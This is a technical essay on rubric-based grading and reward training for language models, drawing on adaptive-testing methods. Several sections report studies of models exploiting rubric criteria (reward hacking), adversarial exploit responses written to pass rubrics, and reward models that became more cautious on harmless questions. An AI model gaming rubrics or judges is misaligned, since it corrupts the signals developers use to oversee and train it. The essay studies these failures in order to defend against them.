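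Some qualities affect the verdicts without being part of the construct, such as how formal a reply sounds. Lee and Li treat these as nuisance abilities and minimise

variance of the intended qualities + δ × variance of the nuisance qualities

with δ between 0 and 1. They prove that this rule gives the smallest possible weighted error in very long tests, if the pool has plenty of questions of each type. In their simulations with 30 questions, each version of the rule also had the lowest error on its own measure.

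But even this rule doesn't guarantee coverage. In one simulated test of 100 questions, it chose only 5 of the 30 types available. D would still be a poor choice in a multidimensional rubric, because P(1 − P) is tiny when almost every reply passes. Developers would also have to estimate a discrimination for every quality, but many rubric datasets are too small to estimate even one reliably. Having experts assign each criterion to a single quality in advance is more realistic. Constraints can then ensure coverage. Veldkamp and van der Linden proposed this combination for human tests in *Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content*.

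### A required core for rubrics

Medical licensing offers a model for combining these methods. Luecht (1996), in *Multidimensional computerized adaptive testing in a certification or licensure context*, considers an exam that must balance content across the whole test to be valid, but selects items adaptively within each reported category to make the subscores more reliable.

A rubric could follow the same plan. Before grading starts, experts mark the criteria whose failure would be serious enough to matter on its own. The judge checks these core criteria on every response to which they apply, and neither the router nor the adaptive loop can drop them. The loop then selects other criteria within the remaining budget, with a minimum number for each quality. The core verdicts also count towards the estimates.

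The core adds fewer verdicts than its size suggests, because the loop would have judged some of its criteria anyway:

extra verdicts per response = Σ (1 − share of responses on which the loop already judges the criterion)

The sum is taken over the core criteria. In the chest-pain rubric, putting B in the core adds no verdicts, and putting D in the core adds one per reply to a three-verdict loop. Suppose a larger rubric has 30 criteria, the loop judges 10 per response, and the core has four. If the loop already judges one core criterion on every response, another on half of responses and the other two on none, the core adds an average of 2.5 verdicts per response. The total of 12.5 is 25% more than the loop alone requires, but less than half of the 30 required by the full rubric.

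A developer could instead keep the budget at 10 and give up 2.5 of the adaptive verdicts. If each adaptive verdict has an information of 0.4 and each extra core verdict only 0.05, the standard error rises by about 10%, from 0.45 to 0.49 with the usual prior. This is a modest loss of precision in exchange for always including every core criterion.

If the aim is only to estimate how often a system fails D, judging a random sample of replies takes less work than judging them all. A sample of 400 would estimate a 5% failure rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. But a dangerous reply outside the sample could still be published or rewarded, so preventing that requires a verdict on D for every reply.

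Core failures also need separate treatment in the results. The weakest option is to report a safety score next to the overall score, which at least keeps good writing from making up for missing emergency advice. A stronger option is a veto, where one core failure caps the score or rejects the response. *Mind2Web 2* uses a similar rule, in which a failed "critical" criterion fails its whole branch.

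Vetoes are very sensitive to judge errors because real failures are rare. Suppose 5% of replies fail D and the judge is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. It will fail 14% of the replies, and only about a third of those will lack the emergency advice. Judging every failed reply a second time adds an average of 0.14 verdicts per reply. If a veto requires two failures and the errors are independent, 81% of the vetoes will be correct, but the share of real failures caught will fall from 90% to 81%. Where missing a failure would do serious harm, it may be better to have a person review every reply that the judge fails the first time.

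In reward training, a veto that sets the reward to zero can remove too much information. If all eight responses to a prompt fail D, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from their other differences. Using a large penalty instead keeps those differences and still ranks any response that passes D above those that fail it.

### Importance-aware weighting

The weights can also reflect how important each criterion is. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example in which equal weights favour a wrong answer about the capital of France because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper's method asks a language model which criterion in each pair from the rubric matters more for the prompt. It presents each pair in both orders and counts a preference only if the two answers agree.

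These comparisons form a matrix. The entry for a pair is a fixed number α if the first criterion is more important, 1/α if the second is, and 1 if neither is. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps the same proportions when multiplied by the matrix. If the model ranks D above B and B above A, and α is 2, D gets 49% of the weight, B gets 31% and A gets 20%. When the comparisons contradict each other too much, the method shows the model its earlier reasons, has it redo every comparison, and keeps the new set only if it is more consistent.

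On six sets of response pairs with known preferences, the method picked the preferred response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. The paper's headline figure of 5.79% is a relative improvement. The method beat the best competing method on each set by 0.2 to 1.3 points, but Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each set, which may account for part of that lead. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on rewards that used the method's weights had a length-corrected win rate of 37.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.8% for equal weights.

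Like other ways of reweighting criteria, the method still needs a verdict on every criterion for each response. It also needs K(K − 1) comparisons for K criteria, which is 90 for a rubric of 10 and 870 for a rubric of 30. All responses to a prompt share the same weights, so the comparisons are needed only once per prompt, but with eight responses and 10 criteria, the 90 comparisons still outnumber the 80 verdicts.

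Larger weights don't replace a veto either. If the model ranks D above the other four chest-pain criteria, rates those four equally, and α is 2, D gets a third of the weight, so a reply that fails only D still scores 0.67. The comparisons could be more useful for proposing core criteria. Experts would still need to check the list because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare.

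### Are quotas arbitrary?

Quotas partly bring back the arbitrary weights that a statistical model was supposed to replace. For example, the Force Concept Inventory's 33% quota for kinds of forces reflects how many of its questions cover that topic, and nobody has shown that the topic should make up a third of the test.

But a system without quotas also weights qualities, depending on which criteria happen to be in the pool and how well they separate the systems used for calibration. If a developer adds 20 criteria on style, the fitted scale moves towards style even though nobody decided that style matters more. Quotas at least make that decision visible. PISA's quotas come from a published framework that experts can dispute, and most are ranges, which leaves some room for adaptation.

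Moderately wrong weights do much less damage than leaving a quality out. Suppose usefulness should count for 60% of the overall score and safety for 40%, but they are weighted equally. If the two qualities have a correlation of 0.3 and are measured perfectly, the equally weighted score would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the correctly weighted one. Even if the right weights were 80% and 20%, the correlation would be 0.92.

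That argument doesn't justify any particular veto, because a correlation across all responses is weak evidence about a rare, serious failure. Each veto needs its own justification, such as a physician's judgment that a reply without emergency advice is unacceptable however good the rest is. If a developer can't give such a reason, the criterion should stay in the adaptive pool.

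## Criteria that are used too often or never

A rule that always picks the most informative criterion tends to pick the same few. A criterion's exposure rate is the share of examples on which a system uses it. Suppose the adaptive loop stops after two verdicts and grades many chest-pain replies whose quality follows the usual normal distribution. The exposure rate is then 100% for B (names plausible causes), 50% each for A and C, and zero for D and E. The rates add up to the number of verdicts per response, so if the loop uses one criterion less often, it must use another more often.

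### Why tests for people limit exposure

Testing agencies limit how often each question is used mainly because questions leak. An adaptive test can run all year instead of on a few fixed dates, so people who have taken it can remember questions and pass them on. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, notes that the most discriminating questions are at the greatest risk because they appear on the most tests. Leaks of these questions also distort ability estimates the most, because a misleading answer to a highly discriminating question shifts the estimate furthest.

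The other reason is waste, since an agency pays to develop every question, including those its selection rule never picks (Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, 2006, *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*).

### Three ways to spread the use

The oldest remedy is random choice. In a 1983 procedure that Kelly describes, the program picks the first question at random from the five most informative, the second from the four most informative, and so on. From the fifth question on, it picks the most informative one. This helps at the start, when everyone has the same provisional estimate and would otherwise get the same question. But it does little for questions that are never among the most informative. If the chest-pain loop picked at random between the best two criteria, a two-verdict test would still never include D, the emergency advice.

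The Sympson–Hetter rule, from 1985, separates selecting a question from asking it. Each question has a control parameter k between 0 and 1. When the program selects the question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, asks the question only if the number is below k, and otherwise moves on to another one. This gives

exposure rate = k × share of examinees for whom the program selects the question

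If the program selects a question for 80% of examinees and the cap is 40%, k has to be 0.5, so the program asks the question half the times it selects it. A question that the program selects for fewer than 40% of examinees can keep k = 1. The agency can't work out each k separately, because holding back one question makes the program select others more often. It finds the values by simulating the test repeatedly until no question exceeds the cap.

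The rule limits overuse, but Zhuang and colleagues note that it may do little for questions the program rarely selects. The cap also applies only to the average exposure rate. Kelly cites a simulation in which a very hard question had an exposure rate of 20% overall but close to 100% among the most able examinees. Later versions therefore set a separate k for each level of ability. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, by van der Linden and Choi, improves a related method that makes questions randomly ineligible and automatically updates the probabilities to maintain the cap.

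The a-stratified design changes the order of the questions instead. The agency sorts its pool by discrimination and divides it into groups. The first few questions come from the least discriminating group, the next few from the group above, and the last few from the most discriminating group. Within a group, the program picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. This design uses questions that a maximum-information rule ignores. It also saves the most discriminating questions until the estimate is good enough to use them well, as Chang and Ying recommend.

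Questions that discriminate better are often harder too, which makes the groups differ in difficulty, and some questions are again used too often. A refinement called b-blocking spreads questions of similar difficulty across the groups. Barrada and colleagues simulated 30-question tests from pools of 250 in which discrimination and difficulty had a correlation of 0.5. Their measure of uneven use implies that two examinees shared an average of 19% of their questions without blocking and 14% with it, compared with 12% under perfectly even use. Blocking didn't reduce accuracy, as the typical error in estimated ability was 0.302 without it and 0.291 with it.

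Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*, tried random selection on real practice versions of the Duolingo English Test. Their program draws a random value for each question's discrimination, centred on the estimate, and asks the question that is most informative under those values. One section had 3,290 word-recognition questions, of which each person got 18. The most used question made up at most 0.74% of those asked, so about 13% of test-takers saw it. That is low enough that memorising questions would help little, though still about 24 times the rate under even use. The method works without a shared record of past use, so many servers can run it independently, which would be convenient for grading during training.

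All of these methods are more limited with rubrics because the pools of criteria are small. If a judge checks 10 of 20 criteria on each response, the average exposure rate is 50%, so no cap below 50% is possible. A cap of exactly 50% forces every criterion to be used equally often, however little information it carries. The a-stratified design also needs reliable estimates of discrimination, and the small calibration samples typical of rubrics would put many criteria in the wrong group.

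### Known in advance, or optimised too far

Using a rubric criterion too often creates two risks that are easy to confuse. The model that writes the responses may know the criterion in advance, or training may reward the criterion so often that meeting it no longer indicates quality, even if the model never sees the criterion's text.

A criterion known in advance is sometimes like a leaked exam question. A response is complete before the judge starts, so the model must have learned the criterion some other way, such as from a published benchmark in its training data. Zhuang and colleagues report that language models generally do better on benchmarks released before their training data was created than on later ones. If a criterion requires one particular fact, knowing the criterion similarly inflates the score, because the model can state that fact but may lack the wider knowledge it was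 meant to test.

Many criteria remain useful even when the model has seen them. A developer wants every chest-pain reply to say when to seek emergency care, and a reply that does so because the model has read the criterion still contains the advice. Health-SCORE deliberately puts its criteria in the prompt. Reducing the overlap between rubrics, as an exam board would, could also remove the shared anchor criteria that put scores from different rubrics on one scale.

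The danger from training has no close counterpart in exam security. A person takes an exam a few times at most. In one experiment in *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote about 34,000 video scripts and received a reward based on the same six criteria each time. An exposure cap wouldn't prevent exploitation. If the judge applied an exploitable criterion to only 40% of responses, exploiting it would still raise the average reward, so training would still push the model toward exploiting it, only more slowly.

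Training can make a criterion uninformative in two ways. The model may have learnt to do what the criterion was meant to test, which means the criterion's difficulty is now far below the quality of the responses. Or the model may have found a way to satisfy the wording without the intended quality, and the criterion's discrimination has fallen towards zero. Every response passes in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the verdicts on that criterion which has happened.

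Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, interpret exploitation as overfitting to a single version of the rubric. This is a reason to change the rubric during training, but they also warn that feedback loops can develop and the criteria can drift when the rubric and the model change together.

### DR Tulu: a rubric that changes at every step

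Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a small model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model reads search results for each prompt and writes a set of initial criteria, which the judge uses throughout.
2. At each training step, the model in training writes several responses to a prompt.
3. A second model reads the responses, the searches behind them and the current rubric, and writes up to five new criteria. Some reward strengths or newly found facts that the rubric doesn't cover, and others penalise faults.
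4. The judge scores every response on the initial criteria, the surviving added ones and the new ones, and the training algorithm updates the model.
5. The system removes every added criterion on which all the responses got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Selecting criteria that separate the model's responses keeps the training signal strong because the algorithm uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the share of responses that pass. With eight responses, it is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when seven pass and zero when all pass. As the model improves, criteria that still separate its responses replace those that no longer do.

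But the rule measures only how much the verdicts vary and ignores discrimination, so the system would also tend to keep a criterion that the judge decided at random, or one about a difference in style unrelated to quality. The method therefore relies on the second model to write criteria that better responses are more likely to meet.

Once the system removes a criterion, it no longer checks whether responses meet it. In a small experiment on a single question, some responses included irrelevant computer code. New criteria penalised the code, and it became less common. Once no response contains code, all responses get the same score on those criteria, so the system removes them. If the code comes back, the rubric won't penalise it until the second model notices the fault and writes a new criterion. The initial criteria don't have this problem because the system never removes them.

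The system is especially prone to dropping criteria that replies rarely fail. About 95% of average chest-pain replies satisfy D, so all eight replies in a group would satisfy it about two-thirds of the time. If D were one of the added criteria, the system would drop it in those cases. The rule also drops criteria that every response fails, and those may describe what the model has yet to learn.

On four benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 53.9 to 65.6. The changing criteria account for a small part of that gain. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, the average over three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, though the gap was still growing. They also found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always have the best benchmark scores. They suggest one possible reason is that a model can learn to score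 well with the particular judge used in training.

### RARE: how quickly criteria wear out

Tian and colleagues replace fewer criteria. Their model writes eight scripts for each prompt, and a criterion can be replaced only if all eight get full marks on it. They keep a criterion if every script does badly on it. A language model then writes up to three replacements aimed at differences between the scripts that the remaining criteria don't capture, and the judge scores the same eight scripts on them before the script-writing model's weights are updated. In the most successful version, each new criterion describes a flaw, and a script gets full marks if it avoids that flaw.

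On twelve fixed measures of script quality, this version averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for training with fixed criteria for each prompt. An adaptation of DR Tulu's method scored only 70.4, but that method was built around web research, which script writing doesn't involve. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, which could favour the method. But human raters agreed with the result, preferring RARE's scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed-rubric scripts in 13.

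The training records show that criteria are hard to keep informative. In 78.2% of 3,336 rounds of replacement, the new criteria gave the eight scripts different scores. In the rest, they separated the scripts no better than the old ones had. Tian and colleagues also followed 846 new criteria that had left room for improvement and that the judge reused unchanged on the second pass through the training prompts. On that pass, all eight scripts got full marks on 24.5% of these criteria.

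At the end of each pass, the model wrote eight new scripts for each of 939 prompts, and the judge scored them on both the retired criteria and their replacements. The table shows how often at least one of the eight scripts got less than full marks.

| Criteria | After the first pass | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | 44.0% | 33.7% |
| Replacements | 53.4% | 43.4% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the scripts still largely met the earlier requirements. The average score on the retired criteria was high, at 0.94 after the first pass and 0.96 after training, with little sign of progressive forgetting. But the retired criteria would have revealed a fault almost as often as the new ones did, so many of them were still useful when the system dropped them.

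Chance probably explains much of this. Eight scripts can all pass a criterion that a ninth would fail. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four scripts from each group of eight, 13.2% of the time all four had full marks but at least one of the others did not. With six scripts, the figure was 4.7%. A group of eight must sometimes be misleading in the same way, so waiting for a second unanimous group before retiring a criterion would prevent some of these mistakes.

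### Agreement between judges is not resistance to exploitation

A criterion that remains after training may still be easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues attacked reusable rubrics with responses meant to score well while violating a criterion's intent. A judge scored each response from 0 to 10, and another model, which didn't see the scores, checked whether the response violated that intent. An attempt counted as a verified exploit if it scored at least 7 and the second model confirmed the violation.

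Krippendorff's α measures agreement between judges. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Among six methods of producing rubrics, AgentEval had the highest agreement (0.58) and an exploit rate of 33%. Inverse CAI had nearly the same agreement (0.56) but the highest exploit rate, 52%. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement (0.32) and the lowest exploit rate (30%). Judges can agree because they all read a criterion equally literally, in which case the same exploit may work on all of them.

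Roy and colleagues edited PReMISE's own rubrics with changes such as stating when a criterion applies and capping the score when a response has a particular fault. The edits cut the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement (α) fell only from 0.531 to 0.519, because Roy and colleagues limited how much of a drop they would accept. Without that limit, the exploit rate fell to 29.9% and α to 0.488. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at about 65% throughout, so an ordinary test of the rubrics would not have shown the improvement.

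These rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the checking model had identified in a sample. If that applies equally before and after the edits, the true rates would be closer to 34% and 26%, plus any exploits the model missed. By the original count, more than a third of the attacks still worked after the edits. Roy and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

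In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on repaired rubrics. Their system, RubricArmor, looks for weaknesses in each prompt's rubric before training begins. An attacking model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

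On nine sets of response pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics favoured the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. Writing responses designed to exploit the rubric seems to matter. Accuracy was 72.8% when the system wrote test responses without trying to exploit the rubric, and 71.7% when it looked for weaknesses without writing any responses.

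In reinforcement learning with three models, RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy test, which uses ordinary response pairs that an exploitable rubric can still rank well. However, the repairs stop when training starts, so the model being trained may find exploits that the attacker didn't.

### Rechecks, minimum rates and held-out criteria

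Random rechecks apply a retired criterion to a small random sample of later responses. They can add little judging. With 50 retired criteria and a 2% chance of rechecking each, the judge gives one extra verdict per response on average. If the model starts failing one of these criteria on 10% of responses, 30 rechecks of that criterion have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. At the 2% rate, 30 rechecks take about 1,500 responses.

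This kind of rechecking works for criteria shared by many prompts. A criterion written for one prompt is harder to recheck because the prompt may come up only once or twice in training. The developer then has to generate new responses to it, as Tian and colleagues did. They used these rechecks only to study finished runs and did not test whether restoring a failed criterion during training improves the model.

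A minimum exposure rate builds the rechecks into the selection rule by giving every criterion a known chance of use, which also makes inverse-probability weighting possible. In reward training, keeping a criterion that all the responses satisfy requires a few extra verdicts but does not harm the signal, and if one response fails it, that response loses reward immediately. However, at a rate of 10%, nine in ten failures go unpunished, so the most serious criteria belong in a required core.

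*A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* reports simulations of tests for people in which the progressive-restricted selection method administered almost every item in both small and large pools. Neither DR Tulu nor RARE sets a minimum exposure rate for the criteria it retires. DR Tulu's initial criteria have an exposure rate of 100%, but Shao and colleagues' comparisons don't separate the benefit of keeping them from the benefit of writing them well.

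Developers use held-out criteria only to check the model, not to reward it. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the model may be exploiting the training criteria or learning something too narrow. This remedy has the most evidence from AI systems. RARE's twelve fixed measures served this purpose, as did the external benchmarks in DR Tulu, which revealed the mismatch between benchmark performance and training reward.

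The held-out check needs a different judge as well as different criteria, because a judge that is too lenient towards long responses, for example, would inflate both scores. Developers also have to avoid using the held-out score too often to choose between training runs, or they will gradually select models that happen to suit those criteria. The tests of Rubric Response Theory showed that two halves of one rubric can rank the same responses very differently, so a gap between scores on the training and held-out criteria is weak evidence unless it appears in averages over many prompts.

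## Choosing criteria by where two responses differ

A preference label depends only on the gap between two responses' scores. If the judge scores responses A and B on the same k criteria with equal points, that gap is

gap = (1/k) × Σ (x_A − x_B)

A criterion that both responses satisfy, or both fail, adds zero to the sum and can't decide the label. Some systems therefore choose the criteria on which the two responses differ. For chest-pain replies, such a rule would choose criterion D (says when to seek emergency care) whenever only one reply gives the advice, which happens in about 9% of pairs of average replies. The adaptive loop never reaches D within three verdicts. But a judge must first compare the two responses to find where they differ, and a judge's mistake looks the same as a real difference.

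### The safety rules with the largest differences

For their pool of safety rules, Li and colleagues started with 400 written by GPT-4 and kept the 100 least alike. A language model, Llama3-70B, answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" when asked whether a response follows a rule. The rating is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it runs from −1 to 1. Without the "irrelevant" option, the ratings fluctuated on rules unrelated to the prompt.

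For each pair, the method selects the five rules with the highest value of

|rating of A − rating of B| + γ × relevance

where relevance is the similarity between the text embeddings of the rule and the prompt, and γ is 2. The response with the higher average rating on those five rules gets the "preferred" label. Relevance has limited influence. In one published example it ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, so it could offset a difference in ratings of at most 0.36, while differences can be as large as 2.

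To train the classifier that predicts these five rules, Li and colleagues had Llama3-70B rate 63,000 pairs on all 100 rules. They then used the classifier on 1,000 new pairs, so Llama3-70B had to rate the responses in each pair on only five rules.

They also offer a proof that choosing the largest differences gives the most information about the true preference. It treats each rule as a voter. If the ratings differ by d, the rule votes for the better response with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−|d|)), and its vote carries

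1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This increases with |d|. The proof assumes that votes are independent once the true preference is fixed, and it adds up their information.

Adding up the information from each rule is a mistake. Five rules with the largest possible difference would carry 0.47 bits each, or 2.4 bits together, but a choice between two responses contains only 1 bit. The conclusion still holds. Adding random errors to a more accurate vote can make it equivalent to a less accurate one, so replacing a less accurate vote with a more accurate one can't lose information. The main weakness is that the proof assumes a larger difference makes a rule more likely to be right, which is most of what had to be proved.

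### How much the safety rules helped

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on their labels and tested it on the 740 safety pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. In January 2025, the model had the highest safety score on the leaderboard. The table compares it with models trained on the same 1,000 pairs with different labels.

| Labels used for training | Pairs ranked correctly |
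|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 92.7% |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8% |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3% |
| All 100 rules | 93.9% |
| Five rules chosen by the classifier | 95.1% |

The gain over using all the rules is nine pairs out of 740, and part of it may come from tuning, because Li and colleagues compared different numbers of rules and values of γ on the same benchmark. Averaged over two training runs, five rules scored 94.9%, while three and ten both scored 93.9%. With γ at 0.1, close to the pure difference rule in the proof, the score was 93.4%, about the same as for random rules.

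The model also became more cautious. Compared with the starting model, it ranked 26 more pairs correctly on questions that a model should refuse, but 8 fewer on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs from a dataset of human preferences. Their labels led to a higher overall score than the human labels (93.7% against 91.2%), but lower accuracy on the harmless questions (89.6% against 94.0%). Most of the rules in the pool reward caution, which probably explains both changes.

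### OpenRS: new criteria for every pair

*Open Rubric System* describes OpenRS, a system from Alibaba that has no pool of criteria. It has a fixed guideline on what makes a response good, and a language model uses it to write criteria for each pair:

1. The model identifies red lines for the prompt, such as safety risks, strict instructions and facts that a response must not get wrong.
2. It lists the one to five most decisive differences between the responses and marks each as a veto, core, important or a highlight.
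3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria, using the guideline as a reference.
4. It compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 (A is much worse) to 2 (A is much better). If only one response crosses a red line, the verdict is −100 or 100.
5. A separate calculation takes the weighted average of the verdicts.
6. The system repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. If the two results favour different responses, it labels the pair "Same".

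The guideline came from a search over many edited versions, each scored by how well it predicted about 2,000 human preferences. Replacing the original guideline with this one, while keeping the prompt the same, raised accuracy on RewardBench v2, a harder successor to the first benchmark, from 85.4% to 90.7%.

Across four benchmarks, OpenRS averaged 89.4% and the best conventional reward model averaged 84.3%, but the OpenRS judge had 235 billion parameters and the reward model had 8 billion. In a fairer comparison, with both built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, OpenRS still had a clear lead, scoring 82.6% to the reward model's 77.6%.

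An ablation tests whether the differences help. PPE Preference consists of real users' votes, and the table uses its Chinese portion.

| What the model uses to write the criteria | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| The prompt and both responses | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| The prompt, both responses and a list of their differences | 90.7% | 82.3% |

This is better evidence for choosing criteria by differences than the safety rules provide, but most of the gain comes from showing the model the responses, not from listing their differences. A model that sees both responses may form an overall preference and then write criteria to support it, a risk that *Open Rubric System* acknowledges. Accuracy could then rise because that preference is good, even if the criteria add little.

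In reinforcement learning, replacing a conventional reward model with OpenRS raised the average over five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. One benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, accounts for 2.1 of those 2.9 points. A version that scored each response separately reached 69.4, so comparing responses directly seems to matter more than having a rubric.

### What happens on a tie

Suppose two responses both satisfy all 20 criteria in a rubric, and the judge makes independent errors on 5% of verdicts. A false difference appears on a criterion if the judge is wrong about exactly one of the responses, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The chance of at least one false difference is

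1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰ = 0.86

so the judge finds a difference in about 86% of tied pairs. A system that labels each pair by the criterion with the largest difference would label all of them, and every label would be noise. If the responses really differ on one criterion, the judge will find 2.7 differences on average, and 1.8 of them will be false.

False differences still occur when every criterion is judged, but each has less effect on the score. When the score covers all 20 criteria, one false difference changes the gap in pass share by 0.05. If the developer treats gaps of up to 0.10 as ties, only 7% of truly tied pairs get a label. If the system instead keeps the five criteria with the largest differences, the same false difference creates a gap of 0.20, and 69% of truly tied pairs get a label. This is the same kind of error as selecting criteria with overestimated discrimination, but here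 it affects each label directly.

With graded ratings, some rule will always show the largest difference between two responses, even if they are equally good. If the differences on 100 rules are pure noise, the five largest will average about 2.3 standard deviations in size.

Random mistakes favour each response equally often, so they mostly make the reward model's training less efficient. Consistent mistakes are worse because they bias the reward model. If the judge is too lenient towards long responses, the false differences will tend to favour the longer response, and the reward model will learn to give longer responses higher scores.

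### Confirming a difference before using it

One remedy is to judge both responses on every criterion three times and take the majority verdict. Another is to judge them on every criterion once, then judge them again on the criteria where they seemed to differ and use only the new verdicts for the label. The table shows the results of both remedies for the example with 20 criteria and 5% errors.

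| Procedure | Verdicts per tied pair | Tied pairs with a false difference | Chance of keeping a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict each | 40 | 86% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 120 | 25% | 99% |
| Fresh verdicts where the first ones differ | 44 | 17% | 82% |

Fresh verdicts remove more false differences with about a third of the judging, but they also lose more real ones. This is usually worthwhile when prompts and responses are easy to produce, because a developer can replace a lost pair with a new one.

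Both remedies depend on errors being independent. A judge asked again tends to repeat its mistakes, so fresh verdicts from a different judge offer more protection.

The classifier that Li and colleagues trained picks five rules for a new pair before Llama3-70B rates that pair, so random errors in those ratings can't affect the choice. Random errors in the ratings of the 63,000 training pairs should also partly average out. But Llama3-70B rates both the training pairs and the new pairs, so the classifier can learn to pick rules on which that model is consistently wrong.

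A system also needs a way to record a tie. Under the published labelling rule for the safety data, response B wins unless A has a higher score, so B wins every tie. This rarely matters with graded ratings, but it would matter with yes-or-no verdicts.

OpenRS allows ties through the "Same" label. With its main judge, it gave this label to between 6% and 20% of pairs on the four benchmarks. The share was higher during reinforcement learning, where it rose from about 30% to 45%, because responses from one model are more alike. Reversing the order of the responses doesn't detect every tie. If the system picked a winner at random each time, the two results would agree for half of the tied pairs, and those pairs would still get a preference label. A judge that tends to favour whichever response comes first would contradict itself more often, so fewer tied pairs would get a preference label.

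Ties also complicate the benchmark results. On PPE Preference, the reported accuracy of 82.3% and the 20.1% of pairs labelled "Same" add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must either exclude ties or give them some credit. If it excludes them, giving each tie half credit would reduce the score to 75.8%. The best conventional reward model scored 79.6% and had to choose a winner for every pair.

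### A large difference may not matter

In one example that Li and colleagues publish, a user asked for an answer in the style of Chandler, a character in the sitcom *Friends* known for sarcasm. One reply was friendly and the other sarcastic. The replies differed most on three rules, which were about avoiding rudeness, avoiding judgmental language and keeping a polite tone. The friendly reply therefore got the "preferred" label, even though the user had asked for Chandler's tone.

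This example also breaks both assumptions of the proof. The difference on the rudeness rule was 1.76, which under the proof's assumptions means an 85% chance that the rule favours the better reply, regardless of what the user asked for. The other two rules measure nearly the same thing, but the proof assumes all three are independent, so together they imply 99% confidence.

In another example, a user wanted topics for short videos about pets. The method selected several rules, including one on privacy and one on balancing innovation and safety. It left out the rule on animal welfare, which was among the most relevant in the pool, because both replies satisfied it. That omission was reasonable, but it was a mistake to replace the rule with ones that hardly matter for this request, since the replies may have been equally good.

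Choosing different criteria for different pairs can also produce labels that contradict one another. Suppose a judge rates three replies about chest pain from 0 to 1 on each of three criteria.

| Reply | Plain language | Plausible causes | Emergency advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the criterion with the largest difference decides each label, the first reply beats the second on plain language, the second beats the third on causes, and the third beats the first on emergency advice. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot match all three labels. Averaging ratings over a fixed set of criteria can never produce such a cycle, and here all three replies would tie at 0.5.

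Even without cycles, the labels reflect a mixture of qualities that nobody chose. The more widely responses vary on a quality, the more labels it determines. The reward model learns this mixture as if it were a single standard.

OpenRS reduces but doesn't remove this problem by weighting criteria by importance and letting a crossed red line outweigh everything else. During reinforcement learning, it compares each response with one randomly chosen reference response from the same group and writes new criteria for each comparison. One response might beat the reference by 1 point for clarity and another by 1 point for safety, and the training algorithm would reward them equally. A red-line veto also makes false differences more harmful, since one mistaken verdict on a red line can decide the label.

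### Adaptive comparative judgement in schools

Schools and exam boards had a similar problem with comparative judgement, a method that uses no rubric. Teachers look at two pieces of work and say which is better, and a statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, turns many such judgements into a scale. The adaptive version uses earlier results to pair work of similar quality, because a comparison with an obvious winner provides little information.

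Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial with 357 design portfolios and 28 judges. After four rounds that matched portfolios with the same number of wins, the program chose pairs about 0.67 units apart on the estimated scale, which gives the better portfolio odds of 2 to 1. The judges made about 3,400 comparisons, less than 6% of all possible pairs. The reported reliability was

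1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimates) = 0.95

which estimates the share of the variance that reflects real differences in quality. In a later study, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

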